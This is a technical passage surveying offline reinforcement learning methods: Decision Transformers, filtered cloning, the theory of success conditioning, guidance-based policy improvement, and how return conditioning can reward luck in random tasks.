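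Chen and colleagues note that filtering has a practical drawback. Someone has to choose the percentage to keep, and can find the best one only by running the resulting policies. But a return-conditioned model has a similar problem with its target, which Emmons and colleagues had to tune for every task.

### Does it need a transformer?

Emmons and colleagues used a plain feed-forward network with two hidden layers instead of a transformer. Its inputs were the current state and the average reward per remaining step, with no history. On the nine walking datasets, this much simpler network averaged 71.7, nearly matching the Decision Transformer's 74.7 and the 74.0 from cloning the best 10% of trajectories.

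The choice of label made a much bigger difference in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. With returns as labels, the small network scored 25.6 and the Decision Transformer 19.8. The small network scored 53.5 when its label was a location in the maze. That version had an advantage, because a location gives the network information about what the reward is for.

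Simple networks still need tuning, though. Emmons and colleagues had to adjust both the network's size and the amount of regularisation (measures against memorising the data), and the usual check on held-out data was a poor guide to performance. On some kitchen tasks, settings with nearly identical prediction errors differed in return by a factor of up to 1.4.

*How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?* (2022) describes a similar experiment that replaced the transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The LSTM version quickly learned to balance a pendulum upright, while the Decision Transformer struggled. On the harder task of swinging the pendulum up, only the LSTM version reached a high return, though not in every run.

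Bhargava and colleagues trained a transformer with neither returns nor history to separate the effect of the network from the effect of the return label. On a task of moving a can with a robot arm, the data came from a program at different stages of training, so its quality varied. This transformer succeeded 49% of the time, and adding the return label raised that to 93%. On a harder assembly task with a small set of skilled human demonstrations, the label made no real difference (52% without it and 53% with it) because every demonstration was a success. Cloning with a small feed-forward network reached 79% on the same human data, so the transformer hurt performance there.

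The returns may not need to be tokens at all. Successive returns-to-go differ only by the reward received in between. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that all but the latest are therefore redundant in standard problems, where past observations and actions already contain everything relevant about the past. They remove the returns from the sequence and use only the latest one, to rescale and shift the network's output just before it predicts the action. This shortens the sequence by a third and raises the average on the nine walking datasets from 75.0 to 82.6.

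However, redundancy doesn't seem to explain the gain. When Wang and colleagues kept the original design and only hid the older returns from the network, no score changed by more than 1.5 points. How the return enters the network seems to matter more. Nearly half of the total improvement comes from a single dataset, Hopper medium, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. On the number puzzle 2048, the old and new designs performed the same.

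Attention is clearly useful when the right action depends on something that happened much earlier, but only if that event is still in the window. The computation it needs grows with the square of the window's length, so very long windows need a lot of it. *Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) adds a memory that keeps updating some of the network's weights while the model acts. In tests of remembering instructions, the model could use information from 20 times further back than the window reached.

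### When is it the best choice?

Bhargava and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer, CQL and behaviour cloning under many conditions. On the nine walking datasets with normal rewards, CQL averaged 83.6 and the Decision Transformer 77.5. When all of the reward was delayed to the end of each episode, CQL fell to 40.8, while the Decision Transformer slipped only to 76.6. On two robot-arm tasks with machine-generated data and a reward only for success, the Decision Transformer succeeded 88% of the time, behaviour cloning 57% and CQL 30%.

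The results were different when people supplied the data. Cloning succeeded in 91% of attempts after training on skilled operators' data and in 60% after training on data from the least skilled. The Decision Transformer succeeded in 83% and 52%, and CQL in 46% and 6%. Even the least skilled operators were usually trying to do the task properly, so return labels had less bad behaviour to filter out.

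When the researchers trained on only the highest-scoring trajectories, CQL reached its best performance with about 5% of the data, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20%. Adding worse trajectories sometimes harmed CQL but never the Decision Transformer. CQL did better on a humanoid robot with a very detailed state, and under heavy random noise when the data were poor. It also scored 19.9 to the Decision Transformer's 6.7 in a maze with a genuinely sparse reward, probably because the maze requires joining parts of different trajectories. Sparse rewards are therefore not a sufficient reason to choose the Decision Transformer.

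Bhargava and colleagues also tried a form of filtered cloning, which worked best on the top 20% to 40% of the data, but their main comparisons cloned all of it. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the study's sparse-reward experiments and added filtered cloning. On the walking robots, they kept the top 10% of trajectories and cloned them with a small feed-forward network. This averaged 78.2, against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, and scored higher on seven of the nine datasets. On the robot arm, they kept only the successful attempts, about one in six, and cloning succeeded 89% of the time, against 86% for the Decision Transformer.

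These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so it is safer to call the two methods equal than to conclude that filtering is better. But the Decision Transformer took about three times as long to train as filtering and had about twice as many parameters. The gap in scores was clearest on the medium-replay data, where filtering averaged 69 and the Decision Transformer 59, even though a return label ought to help most on those datasets because they have the widest mix of good and bad behaviour.

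Omori and colleagues explain simply why the methods perform alike. If the current state contains everything relevant, a history adds nothing. That leaves the return label, which has the same effect as filtering when the reward is a yes or no, as in the delivery example. They also trained a Decision Transformer on the filtered data. It did slightly worse than the ordinary one on the walking robots (72.9 against 75.4), so the poor trajectories may have helped the ordinary one a little. Their conclusion covers robots whose state is a short list of measurements, but not games that a network has to learn from images, where filtering had failed badly.

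*A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Caunhye and Jeewa, 2025) has a similar gap in its tests on a four-legged walking robot. In the sparse-reward version, the best quarter of trajectories got a reward of 1 and the rest got 0. The Decision Transformer was clearly ahead on only one of four datasets, the mixture of medium and expert data, where it scored 120.6 against 103.4 for CQL. With normal rewards on that same dataset, it scored only 90.2. It did better with the cruder label, probably because the label separated the expert attempts from the mediocre ones. But a developer with such a label could also just clone the best quarter, and Caunhye and Jeewa did not try this.

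*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group that removed the return tokens, has the broadest comparison from 2026. It lists averages on the nine walking datasets of 76.2 for the original Decision Transformer, 80.6 for CQL and 82.6 for its own design. *Decision ConvFormer* (2023), which replaces attention with filters that combine only nearby steps, reaches 82.2. The group's earlier paper still listed CQL's outdated average of 63.9, and the highest average in its table was 84.1, for a variant of the Decision Transformer guided by a value function.

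The newer designs have a much larger lead on tasks with a simulated human hand, such as turning a pen or using a hammer. Over six datasets, CQL averaged 15.6, behaviour cloning 17.5, the original Decision Transformer 32.2 and the new design 53.1. These tasks have few demonstrations, and their rewards change abruptly. Here the new design does use the whole sequence of returns, because a sudden change in reward can indicate an event that is barely visible in the state.

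Part of that lead may come from weak baselines. On the pen task with human data, Wang and colleagues report scores of 37.5 for CQL, 63.9 for cloning and 79.5 for the Decision Transformer. On their version of the same task, Bhargava and colleagues report 72.5 for CQL, 85.7 for cloning and 78.4 for the Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer scored almost the same in both comparisons, but in the second it finished behind cloning. Neither comparison includes filtered cloning on this task.

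## What does conditioning on success optimise?

Imitation involves no search for better actions, whether a developer filters the data or labels them, so it isn't obvious that the new policy should beat the old one, or by how much. We can answer both questions with a short calculation for an ideal learner with unlimited data.

### The formula

Write π₀(a | s) for the behaviour policy and π₊(a | s) for the success-conditioned policy. The latter is the probability that the behaviour policy took action a in state s, given that the attempt went on to succeed. Bayes' rule, which reverses a conditional probability, gives

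π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

The new policy's probability of choosing an action is the old policy's probability multiplied by the success rate after that action and divided by the average success rate in that state. The delivery robot's old policy chose route B 40% of the time, and route B succeeded 50% of the time, against an average of 32%. The new policy chooses route B with probability 0.4 × 0.50/0.32 = 62.5%, which matches the earlier count of successful deliveries.

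An action with an average success rate keeps its old probability, and an action that never led to success drops to zero.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive the same formula for return conditioning, with "the attempt earned return g" in place of "success". Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the success rate after an action is a value function for a reward given when the outcome occurs, so a model trained without a value function still contains one. Dividing the model's conditioned prediction by its unconditioned prediction gives the relative value of each action. Their correction used this ratio to fix the pharmacy deliveries.

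Russo notes that if several policies produced the data, the state in the formula has to include the history of the attempt. Otherwise the current state may not show which policy was acting. This fits the earlier explanation of why history helped the Decision Transformer on Atari.

### The problem that it solves

A new policy can change the success rate by choosing better actions in the states the old policy visited, or by reaching different states. Old data help us estimate the first effect well, but not the second. Trust-region methods therefore maximise the first effect, called the first-order improvement, while limiting how far the new policy may move from the old one. TRPO, one of the baselines in the upside-down reinforcement learning experiments, is a trust-region method.

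Russo proves that success conditioning is the exact solution to a problem of this kind, even though nobody sets up or solves such a problem during training. The measure of movement is the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(a | s) · [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) − 1]²

The sum runs over actions, and the bracket is the relative change in an action's probability. The limit on this divergence is a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

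I(s) = (standard deviation of the success rate across actions / average success rate)²

Both the deviation and the average weight each action by how often the old policy took it. Action-influence is large if the old policy varied its actions and the choice mattered. It is zero if the old policy always took the same action, or if every action worked equally well. In a task with many states, the limit applies to the average over states, with each state weighted by how often successful attempts visited it.

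To prove this, let x be the relative change in each action's probability, and let y be the action's advantage divided by the average success rate. The first-order improvement is proportional to the average of x·y. The limit requires the average of x² to be no larger than the average of y². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best choice under that limit is x = y, which is Bayes' formula rearranged.

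If x equals y, then the averages of x·y, x² and y² are equal. The relative advantage of the new policy, the amount of policy change and the action-influence are therefore equal in every state, which is Russo's identity. For the delivery robot, each is 0.211.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | (0.3875 − 0.32) / 0.32 | 0.211 |
| Policy change (chi-squared) | 0.6 × (−0.375)² + 0.4 × 0.5625² | 0.211 |
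| Action-influence | (0.6 × 0.12² + 0.4 × 0.18²) / 0.32² | 0.211 |

The success-conditioned policy also maximises the average logarithm of the success rate, minus a penalty for a different measure of policy change. The identity is therefore more informative than the optimisation problem, because a developer can use it to estimate how much improvement to expect.

The improvement compounds over longer tasks. Suppose a delivery has two legs with the same choice of routes on each, and it fails if either leg is late. The old policy succeeds 10.2% of the time and the conditioned policy 15.0%, a relative gain of 47%. Russo proves that the relative gain from any state is at least the action-influence at that state, and in this example the gain is more than twice the action-influence.

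The identity also suggests a way to check for improvement without running the new policy and scoring fresh attempts. Russo proposes measuring how much the policy has changed, by comparing the old and new models' action probabilities along successful attempts held back from training. However, a real network's policy can also change for bad reasons, such as memorising a handful of successes, and then the identity does not hold. Russo leaves open how well the check works in large-scale training.

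### When one round does almost nothing

The same identity explains the method's main weakness, which is that it improves the policy slowly when the actions have similar success rates. Russo gives the example of a machine with two arms, which pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The old policy pulls each arm half the time and wins 50% of its pulls. Conditioning on success changes the arms' shares of the pulls to 49.5% and 50.5%, which raises the winning rate to 50.005%. Always pulling the better arm would win 50.5%, so one round closes 1% of the gap between the old policy and the best one. The delivery robot closed 37.5% of its gap because its two routes differed much more.

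Action-influence in this example is only 0.0001. Both arms win about equally often, so a win gives almost no information about which arm was pulled.

For a single pull, the loss is at most half a percentage point, and a method that picks the better arm would need about 20,000 pulls of each to separate them by two standard errors. But the loss compounds in long tasks. If a task required a hundred such pulls to succeed in a row, always choosing the better arm would multiply the success rate by 2.7, while one round of conditioning would multiply it by 1.01. Many tasks consist of long series of actions that each matter very little. Russo suggests that choosing several actions at once might help, because a block of actions can affect the outcome more than any single one.

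When exact success conditioning achieves little, the failure is easy to notice because the new policy looks almost the same as the old one. Exact conditioning also never lowers the success rate, whereas a policy that maximises a faulty value estimate may differ greatly from the old one and perform much worse.

### How cautious is the step?

Chi-squared divergence heavily penalises moving probability onto rare actions, but only lightly penalises dropping common ones. Suppose the old policy chooses among three actions with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Moving all the probability to one of the common actions gives a divergence of about 1, while moving it all to the rare action gives 49.

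Most trust-region methods instead use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two policies' probabilities. TRPO averages over the old policy's actions, so dropping any of them completely makes the divergence infinite. Other methods average over the new policy's actions. That version is closer to chi-squared but still allows much larger increases for rare actions. If the old policy chose an action once in 10,000 times, a limit of 0.21 on this KL divergence lets its probability rise to about 4%, while the same limit on chi-squared lets it rise only to about 0.5%. Russo proves more generally that, for an action with old probability δ, the ceiling on its new probability shrinks like √δ under chi-squared but only like 1/log(1/δ) under KL.

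Bayes' formula also gives a simpler bound. An action's probability can grow by at most a factor of 1/P(success | s), because no action can succeed more than 100% of the time. The delivery robot succeeded 32% of the time, so no route's share could grow by more than a factor of about 3.1. But if the old policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts, an action's share can grow a thousandfold in one round. The bound therefore guarantees a small step only when success is reasonably common.

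Exponential weighting can also use advantages instead of returns:

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(advantage / β)

where β is again the temperature. This is the best policy under a KL penalty. Success conditioning uses the weight 1 + advantage / (average success rate) instead, which grows in a straight line and has no temperature to set. In the delivery example, a temperature of about 0.33 gives the same policy as conditioning. A temperature of 0.1 would raise route B's share to 93%. That is better if the estimated advantages are right, but it also amplifies their errors. With conditioning, the developer neither has to choose a temperature nor gets to.

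### Fresh data turn imitation into a policy gradient

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, is one of the simplest ways to maximise reward directly. It runs the current policy, then adjusts the network to make each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, failures contribute nothing to the update, so REINFORCE only makes the actions in successful attempts more likely, as imitating those attempts does.

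Russo turns this resemblance into an exact statement. Let ρ be the policy's overall success rate, and let the imitation loss be the average of −Σ log π(a | s) over successful attempts. At the moment when the policy has just collected its data,

−(gradient of the imitation loss) = (1/ρ) · (gradient of the success rate)

The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. If the developer collects fresh attempts after every gradient step, imitating successes is REINFORCE with a different step size. If the developer takes many steps on the same data, the later steps lead towards the success-conditioned policy π₊, where progress stops. The difference between imitation and maximisation therefore depends largely on how often the developer collects new data. Fresh attempts usually require many more resources than extra training steps, so developers have a practical reason to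 keep using old ones.

When a language model answers many different questions, the way the developer collects successes also matters. Pooling all correct answers gives the same update direction as REINFORCE, since easy questions supply more of the pool. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) analyse the alternative of sampling answers to each question until a fixed number are correct. Training on those answers maximises the average of log p over questions, where p is the probability of answering a question correctly. GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same question, approximately maximises a different function of p.

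| Method | Function of p that it raises | Weight on a question with p = 1% | Weight with p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 |
| Imitating a fixed number of correct answers | log p | 100 | 2 |
| GRPO (idealised) | 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 2 |

The weight is how much a small increase in p counts towards the objective. Imitation with a fixed quota of correct answers therefore emphasises hard questions much more. But finding one correct answer to a question with p = 1% takes about a hundred samples. If the developer draws only eight samples and skips the question when all of them are wrong, the weight falls from 100 to about 8.

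Davis and Recht see no principled reason to prefer any of these functions over p itself. A flexible enough model that reached the maximum would answer every question correctly under all three. The choice of function affects how the model changes during training, and which questions it does worse on if it can't learn them all.

### Repeating the round

A less extreme option is to finish each round of imitation before collecting new data. For the delivery robot, each round multiplies the odds of route B over route A by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. They go from 0.67 to 1.67 to 4.17, and after six rounds route B's share is above 99%. In general, for tasks with a single decision, Brun and Sun show that the policy after k rounds is

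π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) · P(success | a)^k

This update predates the methods that now use it. Eysenbach and colleagues show that repeatedly collecting data while aiming for success and then imitating the successes is the same as reward-weighted regression, a robot control method published in 2007.

The number of rounds needed depends on how much better the best action is. With the two-armed machine, each round multiplies the better arm's odds by only 1.02, so its share takes 230 rounds to pass 99%.

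Longer tasks can need many more rounds. Brun and Sun prove that, when later rewards count for less, the policy comes within ε of the best achievable value in at most about 1/ε^p rounds, where p depends on the problem. For example, suppose each step's rewards count 90% as much as those of the step before, and the best first action in every state is initially worth at least half the maximum. Then p is about 98, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. This is a worst-case bound, and typical problems may converge much faster. Value iteration, a standard form of dynamic programming, needs only on the order of log(1/ε) rounds, but it requires a model of how the world responds to actions.

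Brun and Sun argue that slowness has advantages. The policy never changes drastically between rounds and never completely drops an action that still sometimes works, so new data continue to include results for the alternatives. A policy that always takes the action currently estimated to be best produces no more data on the others.

### Guidance

Guidance is meant to achieve a similar gain without collecting new data. It comes from image generation, where it makes pictures match their captions more closely by exaggerating the difference between a model's predictions with and without the caption. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies it to policies in a method called CFGRL.

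It starts by dividing the conditioned policy by the unconditioned one and raising the ratio to a power w, the guidance weight:

π_w(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · [π₀(a | s, success) / π₀(a | s)]^w

By Bayes' formula, the ratio is P(success | s, a) / P(success | s). The denominator is the same for every action, so it drops out and leaves

π_w(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · P(success | s, a)^w

A weight of 0 gives behaviour cloning, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary success conditioning. With a weight of 2, the delivery robot's odds of choosing route B are 0.67 × 2.5² = 4.17, the same as after two rounds of conditioning. In a task with one decision, guidance with weight k is equivalent to k rounds, but uses only the original data.

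In longer tasks, repeated conditioning and guidance can move in opposite directions. Suppose a robot first chooses between a tunnel and a bridge, each half the time. The tunnel leads to success 40% of the time. After the bridge, the robot turns left or right at random. A left turn succeeds 60% of the time and a right turn never does, so the bridge succeeds 30% of the time. After one round of conditioning, the robot always turns left, which raises the bridge's success rate to 60%, so the next round raises the robot's chance of choosing the bridge to 53%. Guidance with a weight of 2 still uses the old rate of 30%, so that chance falls to 36%. Higher weights push it towards zero, and the robot's success rate approaches 40%, better than the original 35% but well short of the 60% it could have achieved.

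A robot arm's movements are continuous, so a program can't list every action and raise its probability to a power. CFGRL uses a type of model that starts with random noise and turns it into an action over a series of small steps. At each step, it needs the gradient of the log-probability, which is the direction in which actions become more likely. Taking logarithms turns the power into a multiplication:

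∇ log π_w(a | s) = ∇ log π₀(a | s) + w · [∇ log π₀(a | s, success) − ∇ log π₀(a | s)]

One network can learn both terms. During training, the program hides the success label 10% of the time, so the network also learns to predict actions without it. To choose an action, the program runs the network with and without the label at each of 16 steps and scales the difference between the two predictions by w. The developer can change w after training, whereas methods with a temperature usually need a new training run for each temperature.

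Frans and colleagues prove that a policy cannot get worse when it is reweighted by a non-negative function that never decreases as the advantage rises. This covers every weight of zero or more. But the proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, and combining the two predictions at each noisy step only approximates the intended policy.

### What guidance achieved in simulation

The clearest test uses no value function. Frans and colleagues trained models to imitate recorded behaviour given a later state as the goal, then compared ordinary conditioning (w = 1) with guidance at w = 3. The tasks covered mazes, ball games, moving blocks and solving puzzles. These averages come from the success rates that they report for each task:

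| Simulated tasks | Conditioning | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks with measured states | 19% | 24% |
| The same 17, with a second model choosing subgoals | 28% | 41% |
| 7 tasks with camera images | 10% | 17% |

The gains were uneven. Success at moving a single cube using camera images rose from 13% to 37%, and success in the largest point-robot maze rose from 4% to 30%. Success at moving two cubes using images fell from 10% to 7%, and some puzzles remained almost unsolved. Performance usually rose with the weight, but on some tasks it fell again at high weights. Frans and colleagues suggest that at those weights the policy had moved too far from its data.

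They also tested guidance with a value function, labelling an action as good if its estimated advantage was zero or more. On nine of the simulated tasks, guidance averaged 37%, compared with 28% for exponential weighting with the same kind of noise-based model. On eight robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations, guidance averaged 56% and exponential weighting 46%. CFGRL had the best or joint-best average score on 13 of the 17 tasks. Each result came from only four runs, which often varied widely.

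In this second test, the label is yes or no depending on the sign of the advantage, so P(success | s, a) is either 0 or 1, and raising it to a power changes nothing. In theory, w should have no effect, but in practice higher values of w often improved performance. One possible explanation is that the network blurs the sharp boundary between good and bad actions, so guidance can still exaggerate the difference between them.

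A yes-or-no label also treats a slightly good action the same as an excellent one. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, use the advantage itself as the label, but show that ordinary guidance then has the wrong aim. If the model sees advantages with some random noise of variance σ² added, asking for an advantage of y with weight w gives

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(−w · (y − A)² / 2σ²)

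where A is the action's true advantage. This favours actions whose advantage is close to y. A higher weight makes the match stricter, and actions better than y become less likely along with the worse ones.

They solve this by contrasting a high label y₊ with a low label y₋, rather than a label with no label. The squared terms in A cancel, leaving a weight of exp(w · A · (y₊ − y₋) / σ²), which always favours better actions. This is the same exponential weighting as before, achieved by imitation and guided sampling.

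Zhou and Levine also found that advantage labels often had little effect on the actions of networks trained with them. Moving the label from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the action less than half as much as changing the random noise did. One cause is that the data usually contain only one action for each state, so the network is rarely trained on better and worse actions for the same state. They therefore sampled extra actions from the unconditioned policy, labelled them with a value function, and trained on those too. They also trained a separate network to learn only the adjustment that the label should make.

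Their method did better overall than CFGRL and other established methods on 26 simulated tasks. Much of the improvement seems to come from training the network to respond to its label. On the 20 tasks with data from scripted, varied behaviour, a model trained this way did about equally well with contrastive guidance, ordinary guidance or none. Contrastive guidance was clearly better only on the six tasks with near-expert demonstrations, where a high label can easily fall outside the training data. Performance also fell when the guidance weight was too high.

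### What the guarantees assume

All these theorems compare the new policy with the one that produced the data, so they don't rule out the harm that mixing goals did to the pharmacy deliveries.

They also assume exact conditioning, which no trained network achieves. Russo bounds the damage:

|ρ(trained policy) − ρ(π₊)| ≤ √(M · Δ / 2)

Here ρ is the success rate, Δ is how far the network's prediction loss on a whole successful attempt exceeds the best possible loss, and M measures how much more often π₊ visits a state than the successful attempts did. When a language model writes text, its choices fully determine the next state, so M is 1. An excess loss of 0.02 then limits the difference in success rate to 10 percentage points, but over a 500-token answer that is an average excess of only 0.00004 per token. M can be much larger if past successes depended partly on chance, because π₊ can repeat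 the same actions and get a different outcome.

The success label also has to match the real objective. For returns between 0 and 1, Russo describes how to guarantee this by marking each attempt as a success with a probability equal to its return, so an attempt with a return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of counting as a success. Maximising the success rate is then the same as maximising the average return. If the developer sets a threshold for success instead, the guarantee applies to the chance of beating the threshold, not to the average return.

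Finally, the method doesn't search for new actions, so in theory the robot never tries one like route C. A neural network gives almost every action a tiny probability, so in practice the limit is how many attempts the developer can run. As Davis and Recht point out, if neither the model nor its developer can produce a correct answer at the start, training on correct answers can't make progress.

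## When does asking for a high score reward luck?

Exact success conditioning never makes a policy worse, as long as the success label matches the real objective. Asking for a particular return can break that match. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions. The safe action always returns 0.9, and the risky one returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The data contain both actions equally often. If the user asks for a return of 1, the ideal conditioned policy always takes the risky action, because the safe one never returns exactly 1. Its average return is then 0.1, while always taking the safe action would give 0.9.

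This example, from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, assumes unlimited data and a perfect learner, so more training would not help. Behaviour cloning would do better, because copying the even mix of actions scores 0.5 on average.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that the attempts with the requested return exclude every attempt in which the same actions ended badly, so they don't show how often the gamble fails. Among the attempts that earned 1, the gamble always succeeds, which no policy can achieve in reality.

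In this case, the user can fix the problem by asking for 0.9, but in another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, no requested return fixes it. A good action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time. The rest of the time it takes a bad action, which returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Each action therefore produces a return of 1 in 9% of all attempts, so a policy asked for 1 takes each action half the time and averages 0.5. Asking for 0 is much worse, since the policy then takes the good action about 1% of the time.

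As with routes A and B, conditioning still improves the policy, raising its average from 0.18 to 0.5. The average falls short of the possible 0.9 because the bad action was taken often enough to produce many lucky wins.

### How much can luck cost?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far the ideal conditioned policy can fall short of its target:

E[f(s₁)] − J(π_f) ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

Here f(s₁) is the return requested in the starting state s₁, and E averages it over starting states. J(π_f) is the policy's average return. H is the number of steps in an attempt, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The other two symbols come from the theorem's assumptions.

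*Near-determinism* means that each action in each state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and the probability of anything else is at most ε. The starting state can be random to any degree. If ε is zero, the limit is zero, and the policy gets on average exactly what the user asked for.

*Coverage.* From every starting state, the behaviour policy earns the requested return with probability at least α. This matters because luck explains a larger share of rare results. Suppose a surprise happens at a given step in 0.1% of attempts. If 10% of attempts earn the requested return, the surprise was involved in at most 1% of those. If only 0.2% earn it, the surprise could have been involved in half. This maximum share is the ratio ε/α in the formula.

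The program subtracts each reward from the target as it goes, as the Decision Transformer does, so that later steps still aim for the total the user requested.

The factor H² appears because a surprise can happen at any of the H steps and can reduce the return by up to H. For a ten-step task with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With α = 0.01 the limit is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the largest possible return. A task with only one action shows that the limit can't be improved by more than a constant factor. If that action gives a reward of 1 with probability ε and the user asks for 1, the shortfall is 1 − ε and the formula gives 1 + 2ε.

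In a deterministic task, conditioning finds the best policy if the user requests the best achievable return from each starting state and the data contain that return. Dynamic programming doesn't require the task to be nearly deterministic, or the user to know the best return in advance. Filtered behaviour cloning is no safer than conditioning when outcomes depend on luck, because it also selects attempts by how they happened to turn out. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit of the same form for it.

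This problem mostly doesn't show up on the standard benchmarks because, as Paster and colleagues note, the Atari games and simulated walking robots are deterministic or close to it. The Decision Transformer's scores on them are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle traffic, opponents or conversation.

### How strict should the cut-off be?

A developer can avoid asking for an exact return by counting every attempt above some cut-off as a success. Russo compares this with a faithful label, which marks an attempt as a success with a probability equal to its return. He proves that in any state,

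(gain with the cut-off) / (gain with the faithful label) = √(Ĩ / I) · correlation

The gain is the new policy's expected advantage under the true objective. I is the action-influence under the faithful label, which measures how much the success rate varies between actions relative to its average. Ĩ is the same quantity under the cut-off. The correlation is between the advantages the two labels give to the actions. A cut-off therefore helps if it separates the actions more sharply and still ranks them in roughly the right order.

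The choice between 0.9 and the gamble shows how this can go wrong. With faithful labels, the safe action succeeds 90% of the time and the gamble 10%. The conditioned policy takes the safe action 90% of the time, which raises its average return from 0.5 to 0.82. If only a return of 1 counts as success, the success rates are 0% and 10%. Action-influence rises from 0.64 to 1, but the ranking is backwards, so the correlation is −1. The gain of 0.32 becomes a loss of 0.40, a ratio of −1.25.

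Russo's own example is a machine with 100 arms, which the old policy pulls equally often. One arm is reliable and pays about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but they usually pay close to 0 or close to 1. Calculating the results for a few cut-offs gives:

| What counts as a success | Share of pulls on the reliable arm | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| No conditioning (old policy) | 1.0% | 0.504 |
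| Faithful label | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| A payment above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| A payment above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The reliable arm gives a reward above 0.8 on about 92% of pulls, compared with about 30% for the others, so that cut-off more than doubles the gain from the faithful label. But the reliable arm gives a reward above 0.99 on only about 1.5% of pulls, compared with about 7% for the erratic arms. At that cut-off, the conditioned policy favours the erratic arms and does worse than the policy it learned from. The gain becomes a loss at a cut-off of about 0.97.

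A developer can't find that point from the success labels alone. Keeping the top few per cent of trajectories sets such a cut-off, so a developer who does this needs to check the policy's average return.

### Do more rounds correct the error?

Štrupl and colleagues show that bad luck need not eventually cancel out good luck in upside-down reinforcement learning, even though the method collects fresh attempts in every round. Their example has one step, two actions and two goals that users request equally often. Each action reaches its own goal 60% of the time and the other goal 40% of the time. The best policy always takes the action that matches the requested goal and succeeds in 60% of attempts.

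Relabeling then assigns each attempt the goal it reached. If the two actions are equally common in the data, 60% of the attempts that reached a given goal took the matching action, and 40% took the other one and got lucky. The new policy copies this mix, so its success rate is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%. The next round gives the same result, because the policies for the two goals still average out to an even mix of actions. Even if training starts from the best policy, one round lowers the success rate from 60% to 52%, where it stays.

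"Diverge" in the paper's title means that the policy settles down, but not at the best one. This happens because relabelling mixes attempts made for different goals, as with the pharmacy deliveries. Štrupl and colleagues prove that repeated rounds can't approach the best policy if two goals need different final actions and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. For the policy to choose action 1 almost every time for the first goal, the mixed data would have to consist almost entirely of action 1, but the second goal needs data that consists almost entirely of a different action. The conflict disappears in a deterministic task, because an action that never reaches a goal never gets that goal's label, however common the action is.

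Many real tasks have some randomness, but not much. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when a deterministic task becomes slightly noisy. They assume a finite number of states and actions, unlimited data and a perfect learner. They prove that, after any fixed number of rounds, a small enough amount of noise reduces success only slightly.

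The paper's results for endless rounds are less complete. They cover two special cases, one of which is a deterministic task with a single best policy, and a modified algorithm that mixes some uniformly random choice into the policy every round. This algorithm closely resembles the Online Decision Transformer, a version of the Decision Transformer that keeps collecting data. The results help explain why these methods work on simulated robots with little randomness. Success can be unstable when a task is further from deterministic. The paper includes a random task in which arbitrarily small changes to the probabilities make the success rate jump.

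### When a request looks like evidence

In the examples so far, the chance event happens after the action. Luck can also come before the action, as a fact that the people in the data knew but that isn't given to the model.

Suppose human couriers listen to traffic reports, but a delivery robot trained on their delivery records has no radio. On half of all days a bridge is clear, and the couriers take it and deliver in 10 minutes. On the other days it is blocked, and they take the ring road and deliver in 20. Every 10-minute delivery in the records used the bridge, so a robot asked for 10 minutes always takes it. If a blocked bridge means a 40-minute trip, the robot averages 25 minutes, compared with 20 if it always took the ring road.

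In the record, a ten-minute delivery is good evidence that the bridge was clear. The model treats a request for a ten-minute delivery as the same evidence, but the user chooses the target, so it can't reveal anything about the state of the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a report from DeepMind, explains this as a confusion between observing and acting, and calls the resulting false beliefs delusions.

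The same error occurs when a model treats its own past actions as evidence about the world. In the simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The training data come from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on these data has no information about which box holds the prize, so it picks one at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because every box opened in the data held one, even though the correct probability is still one half.

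The difference is a single factor in Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. Then:

- If someone who knew θ chose the action, belief in θ ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).
- If the model chose the action without knowing θ, belief in θ ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would take action a if θ were true. It must be removed when the model chose the action.

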